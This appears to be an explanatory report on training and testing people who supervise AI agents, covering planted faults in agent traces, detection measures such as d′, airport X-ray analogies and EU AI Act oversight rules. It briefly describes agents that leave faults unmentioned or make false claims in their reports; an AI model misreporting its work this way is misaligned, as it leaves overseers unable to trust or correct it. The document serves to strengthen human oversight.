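The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that knowledge workers regularly practice without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI. Neither source presents a trial showing that such practice helps people supervise AI, and the Norwegian colonoscopy results suggest that some experts may not need it. The case is stronger for junior staff, who could do a larger share of their work by hand and attempt each problem before looking at the agent's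 solution.

The work should exercise the skills that reviewing requires. A payments developer, for example, probably gets better practice from tracing the cause of an unfamiliar error than from writing routine code, since the programmers who had AI help fell furthest behind on debugging.

Employers will also have to make sure that people actually practice without AI. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a more explicit instruction. The participants were paid online workers. Employees may be more likely to follow the rule, but a developer with a deadline has a stronger reason to break it than those workers did.

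**Traces with known faults.** The Berlin experiments suggest what these exercises should contain. They should include both faults that the agent never mentions and false claims in its report, because practice with one kind didn't help with the other. About half the tasks should be sound, or people will learn to flag everything. The reviewer should commit to a verdict and give the evidence for it before seeing the answer. The feedback should then show which test would have exposed a missed fault, not just that the verdict was wrong.

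It is less certain how far this practice carries over to new faults. The students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment had to recognise only seven kinds of fault, but an agent can go wrong in many more ways. A supervisor who has practised on a repeated refund may look for repeated refunds and miss a wrong currency. The exercises should therefore keep changing, and a firm's own past incidents are a good source because they show what its agents get wrong. With half the examples faulty, training also contains far more faults than real work, so good results may not last when faults are rare. Mitchell and colleagues propose also planting known errors among real tasks, but they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the results to judge performance. Supervisors will be more open about what they missed if training results stay out of their appraisals.

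**Stopping and taking over.** A stop drill should include taking over the agent's work, which is harder than stopping it. Suppose the agent has corrected 60 of 150 payments when the order to stop comes. The developer has to work out which 60 customers already have their money, check whether a payment was in progress, and complete the rest by hand. This exercises both their understanding of the current situation and their underlying skill, which the out-of-the-loop problem affects. The drill will also reveal practical gaps, such as a log that doesn't record which payments went through. It should run on dummy accounts. It should sometimes take place after the developer has spent an hour on other work, because a real failure may happen when they aren't following the trace.

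Research on memory has long found that people remember more when they spread practice out than when they do it all at once. The right interval for supervisors is unknown. The Berlin students took their test on the same day as their training, so their results don't show how much they would have retained a month later. A firm could begin with exercises after one week, one month and three months, then lengthen the gap for people who keep doing well. It should restart the schedule when it adopts a new model, since the new model may make different mistakes.

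Daily work can reinforce training. The review form could require supervisors to enter the result they expect before it shows the agent's report, and managers could hold supervisors responsible for the accuracy of what they approve.

The cost model for review gives a rough idea of whether the training is worth the time. Suppose the exercises take six hours a month and cost the firm $75 an hour, or $450 in total. Suppose also that the supervisor reviews 100 billing repairs a month, one in ten is faulty, and catching a fault saves $470 after the cost of correcting it. The training then pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by about ten percentage points. For errors that cost ten times as much, a gain of one point would be enough. If errors cost little and do no harm, the training probably isn't worth doing.

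Nobody knows whether ten points is realistic, but a trial to find out wouldn't need to be large. An employer could randomly assign supervisors to this programme or to a general AI course of the same length, then give everyone new traces to check two months later. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, each group would have to judge about 94 faulty pieces of work. If each person judged six, that would take about 16 people per group, or perhaps 25 because one person's judgements tend to be similar. Many firms already have that many people supervising agents.

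## Testing whether a supervisor is competent

A trial can show whether training works on average, but an employer also needs to know whether a particular supervisor can do the job. Confidence, activity and approvals are easy to record, but none of them shows whether a supervisor is competent. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers were usually confident about work in which they had missed a defect, and many of the checks they ran could not have exposed it. Two supervisors with the same approval count can also differ in competence. If each approves 950 of the same 1,000 tasks, 50 of which are faulty, one might have rejected all the faulty tasks while the other rejected 50 sound ones and approved every faulty one.

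To tell these two apart, the employer has to know beforehand which tasks are faulty. Employers usually plant errors, called seeded faults, and see what the supervisor does with them.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | The share of faulty tasks the supervisor flags | Someone who flags everything scores 100% |
| False alarm rate | The share of sound tasks the supervisor wrongly flags | Someone who flags nothing scores a perfect 0% |
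| Time to detection | The time, or number of agent actions, from when a fault becomes visible until the supervisor flags it | An average leaves out the faults nobody caught |
| Calibration of confidence | How closely stated confidence matches the share of correct judgements | Someone equally unsure about everything can be well calibrated |
| Correct repair | The share of caught faults that the supervisor fixes, or passes to someone who does, without causing new ones | It ignores missed faults |

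Hit rates and false alarm rates only make sense together. Suppose Ana catches 75% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound work, while Ben catches 90% and wrongly flags 40%. Ben catches more faults, but Ana has the higher d′, the measure of how well someone tells faulty work from sound work:

Ana: d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.10) = 0.674 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.96

Ben: d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.40) = 1.282 − (−0.253) ≈ 1.53

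Ben catches more because he is more suspicious. If Ana became suspicious enough to match Ben's 90% catch rate, she would wrongly flag about 25% of the sound work, compared with his 40%.

Suppose one task in ten is faulty, a missed fault costs $500, and each repair or false alarm costs $30. Excluding the cost of the reviews themselves, 100 tasks would cost about $1,745 with Ana, $1,850 with Ben, and $1,445 with Ana if she flagged more tasks. The employer should therefore ask Ana to flag more, which is probably easier than teaching Ben to tell good work from bad. But if a missed fault cost $5,000, Ben would be the safer reviewer until Ana started flagging more.

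How quickly a supervisor detects a fault matters most while the agent is still running. Suppose one supervisor catches four of ten faults after two minutes each, and another catches nine of ten after an average of five minutes. The first has the better average time only because the six missed faults are left out. A fairer measure is the share of faults each person catches before a deadline, such as the moment the agent sends a payment.

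To measure calibration, the employer can ask supervisors how confident they are in each verdict, as a percentage. If a supervisor says they are 90% sure of each of 40 verdicts and gets 28 right, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. Supervisors should know roughly what share of the test tasks are faulty. Otherwise, someone used to one faulty task in twenty will look overconfident on a test where half are faulty, even if their confidence is about right in ordinary work.

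A supervisor who catches 75% of faults and correctly repairs 80% of those has fixed only 60% of the faults. A test that measures only detection would not show this, and it would count a supervisor as successful for recognising a defect they can't fix.

### How many faults a test needs

A supervisor who catches all ten faults in a short test may still miss many in real work. If someone's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that they miss none of *n* faults is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5% and 60 faults, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if someone catches all 60, we can be 95% confident that their miss rate is below about 5%. If they catch all of only ten, we can be equally confident only that it is below 26%. To show that it is below 1%, they would have to catch about 300 faults without a miss.

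Requiring a supervisor to catch all 60 faults is strict, because someone who misses only 1% of faults would still fail about 45% of the time. If one miss is allowed, the test needs 93 faults to support the same 5% limit. Most employers will have to accept a higher miss rate, since the programmers in the experiment missed most of the silent defects. A supervisor who catches 45 of 60 faults has a hit rate of 75%, and the true rate is probably between 63% and 84%. That estimate is precise enough to show that someone is far below the required standard, but not to rank colleagues.

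Comparing d′ takes even more cases. If Ana and Ben each judged 20 faulty and 20 sound tasks, Ana's measured d′ of 1.96 would have a margin of error of about ±1. Each would have to judge around 400 tasks of each kind before their scores could be told apart reliably. An employer should therefore set a minimum standard for individuals and make finer comparisons only between whole teams.

All these calculations assume that the test faults are a fair sample of the faults in real work. Testing a supervisor on sixty repeated refunds provides very little evidence of whether they would notice a leaked password.

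### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have used seeded faults for over twenty years. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that screeners, the officers who inspect the X-rays, learn almost nothing from ordinary work about how well they would spot one. Software called threat image projection therefore inserts recorded X-rays of weapons into some of the images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4%.

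A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the weapon was a fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again with the fake removed, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. The EU prescribes extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results.

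Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They found that a screener's hit rate reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 images, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person. They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes *k* times as long:

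new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability]

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 images and 0.9 takes nearly 390.

The figure of 100 applies only if the images are hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. When nearly all screeners catch nearly all the threats, most of the remaining differences between their scores are due to luck. This may be why *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found a reliability of no more than 0.58 for cabin baggage, where hit rates were high.

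A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fakes. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and Buser and colleagues found that screeners' scores on the fake images predicted the results of nearly 1,200 of these covert tests. The earlier evidence they cite is mixed, with a correlation of 0.31 in one analysis and none in a second dataset. A very low score is therefore a good reason to check someone's work more closely, but it doesn't prove that they would miss a real weapon.

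The cabin baggage system also records only hits and misses on the fakes, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%. Systems that insert images of whole bags can include bags without weapons, which lets them measure false alarms too.

Some fake threat images are easy to recognise. Screeners at one airport judged about a third of the images unrealistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022) describes weapons that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie at a 45-degree angle in a neatly packed bag. Screeners could learn to look for these signs instead of weapons.

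### Planting faults in an agent's work

A screener who misses a fake gun does no harm because the gun exists only on the screen, but a fault planted in billing code will charge real customers if someone releases it.

The employer should therefore plant the fault in a copy, and make sure that approving the copy can't release it. The release system should accept only the original, after checking that it hasn't changed. Likewise, clicking "allow" on a test request to delete a database should do nothing. The supervisor then has to review the original, which may have a genuine fault, just as a screener inspects the bag again. If they flag something in the copy other than the planted fault, someone should investigate that too.

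Realistic faults are harder to make for agents than for X-rays because an agent's work comes with a trace and a report. If the trace shows the agent writing correct code but the file contains incorrect code, an attentive supervisor will notice the mismatch and learn to look for mismatches rather than real faults. The best material is probably a real run that went wrong, kept with its original trace and report. To check for giveaways, the employer can mix planted faults with natural ones and ask experienced reviewers to guess which are which. If they do better than chance, the planted faults need more work.

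Software can make planted faults unpredictable by giving every task the same small chance of carrying one, so that catching a fault doesn't help supervisors predict the next. If faults came in every thirtieth task, or in a batch every Monday, supervisors would soon learn when to pay attention. The faults also need to change. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but a firm would probably have to replace faults faster, because colleagues talk about memorable cases and new models make new mistakes. Supervisors should know that their employer plants faults, as the screeners did, but not when.

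Agent supervisors see far fewer cases than screeners do. Someone who reviews 100 billing repairs a month, with faults planted in 3% of them, would take 20 months to see 60 faults, and the firm will probably have changed models by then. Most testing therefore has to happen outside live work, using tasks already known to be faulty or sound. Reviewing sixty of each, at 20 minutes per review, would take 40 hours, which may be worthwhile for someone overseeing large payments but not for most supervisors. A quicker option is to give ten supervisors six faults each, which would give a rough hit rate for the team but not for any one person. A few faults planted in live work can then show whether people still check as carefully as they did in the test.

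### How test faults change the way people watch

Planting faults makes faults more common, and people search differently when they expect to find something. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 test displays and told students after each one whether it had contained a T.

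With the test displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and their false alarms stayed rare. They also searched for about 3.0 seconds before deciding there was no T, up from 2.8. When the test displays were scattered among the ordinary ones, the share of all displays with a T rose from 10% to 25%. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from this apparent increase in Ts and not from the feedback alone.

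This is good for safety but complicates measurement, because the score measures how well people watch while the employer is planting faults. If 0.5% of an agent's work is naturally faulty and the employer plants faults in another 3%, the supervisor sees seven times as many faults as before. When the planting stops, the supervisor may well catch a smaller share of them. An employer that wants to rely on the score should keep planting faults at about the same rate.

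Students who had to look for both Ts and Os also improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the test displays. Eye tracking showed that the test displays led students to look more at items resembling that letter, but not to inspect more items overall. If this carries over to reviewing code, a firm that mostly plants refund errors will make its supervisors better at finding refund errors, and their scores will overstate how well they find other errors.

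Covert tests show whether screeners who spot fake weapons also find real ones. To check a supervisor of AI agents in a similar way, an expert could thoroughly recheck a random sample of the real work the supervisor has approved. If the supervisor catches 90% of planted faults but the expert keeps finding real ones in approved work, the planted faults are probably too easy or of the wrong kind. The sample must be large, because faults in approved work can be rare. If 5% of the work is faulty and the supervisor catches 60% of the faulty work, only about 2% of what they approve will be faulty, so the expert would find about four faulty tasks in a sample of 200.

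### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has rules on the competence of people who oversee "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design and supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

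As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

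A weaker duty already applies to AI systems generally. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the European Union's amendment specifies that they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

Many agents will fall outside the stricter rules even after 2027. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants as high-risk but doesn't list coding agents in that category. The billing agent probably wouldn't be high-risk either, so its owner would test supervisors because of what errors cost, not because the Act requires it.

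Neither article sets a minimum hit rate or prescribes a test. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that firms tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, asking for example whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a firm could tick every box while its supervisors miss most faults. The auditor could instead test whether overseers detect errors and intervene correctly, which gives better evidence but takes time and expertise that small firms may lack.

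Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding a test where the checklist leaves doubt. For agents that can do serious harm, a test seems necessary even when the checklist raises no doubts, because knowing about automation bias does not reliably prevent it. Langer and colleagues do not specify how often to repeat the test, but a new model or type of task would be a sensible reason to do so.

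### Competence, authority and workload

Article 26 lists authority and support separately from competence, and a test should distinguish them from competence too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for human oversight and applies it to air traffic control, where AI predicts aircraft paths and recommends ways to avoid collisions.

The controllers in this example are highly trained. They may override or ignore the AI's recommendations, and can disable a system that malfunctions. Oversight can still fail if a controller has too much to do, or if it is unclear whether the controller or their supervisor is responsible for acting. Controllers can't pause the aircraft while they work this out. More training would not solve either problem, but the supervisor can split a busy sector so that each controller handles fewer aircraft. The example is the researchers'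 analysis, not a study of actual incidents, so it doesn't show how often each problem occurs.

An employer can look for the same problems by testing an agent's supervisor under different conditions, with equally difficult sets of faults. These are invented results for three payments developers:

| Faults caught in a quiet room | Faults caught at normal workload | Faulty work kept from release | Likely problem |
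|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 37% | Competence |
| 80% | 45% | 44% | Workload |
| 80% | 77% | 40% | Authority |

The first developer needs practice or a different job. The second can recognise faults but lacks the time or attention to do so at work, and should run fewer agents. Airports also limit screeners' workload, however skilled the screeners are. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets screeners inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time.

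The third developer finds the faults, but somebody else releases the work anyway. The employer should let this developer block releases. If a manager overrules a block, the employer should record who did so and why, so that nobody later assumes the developer missed the fault.
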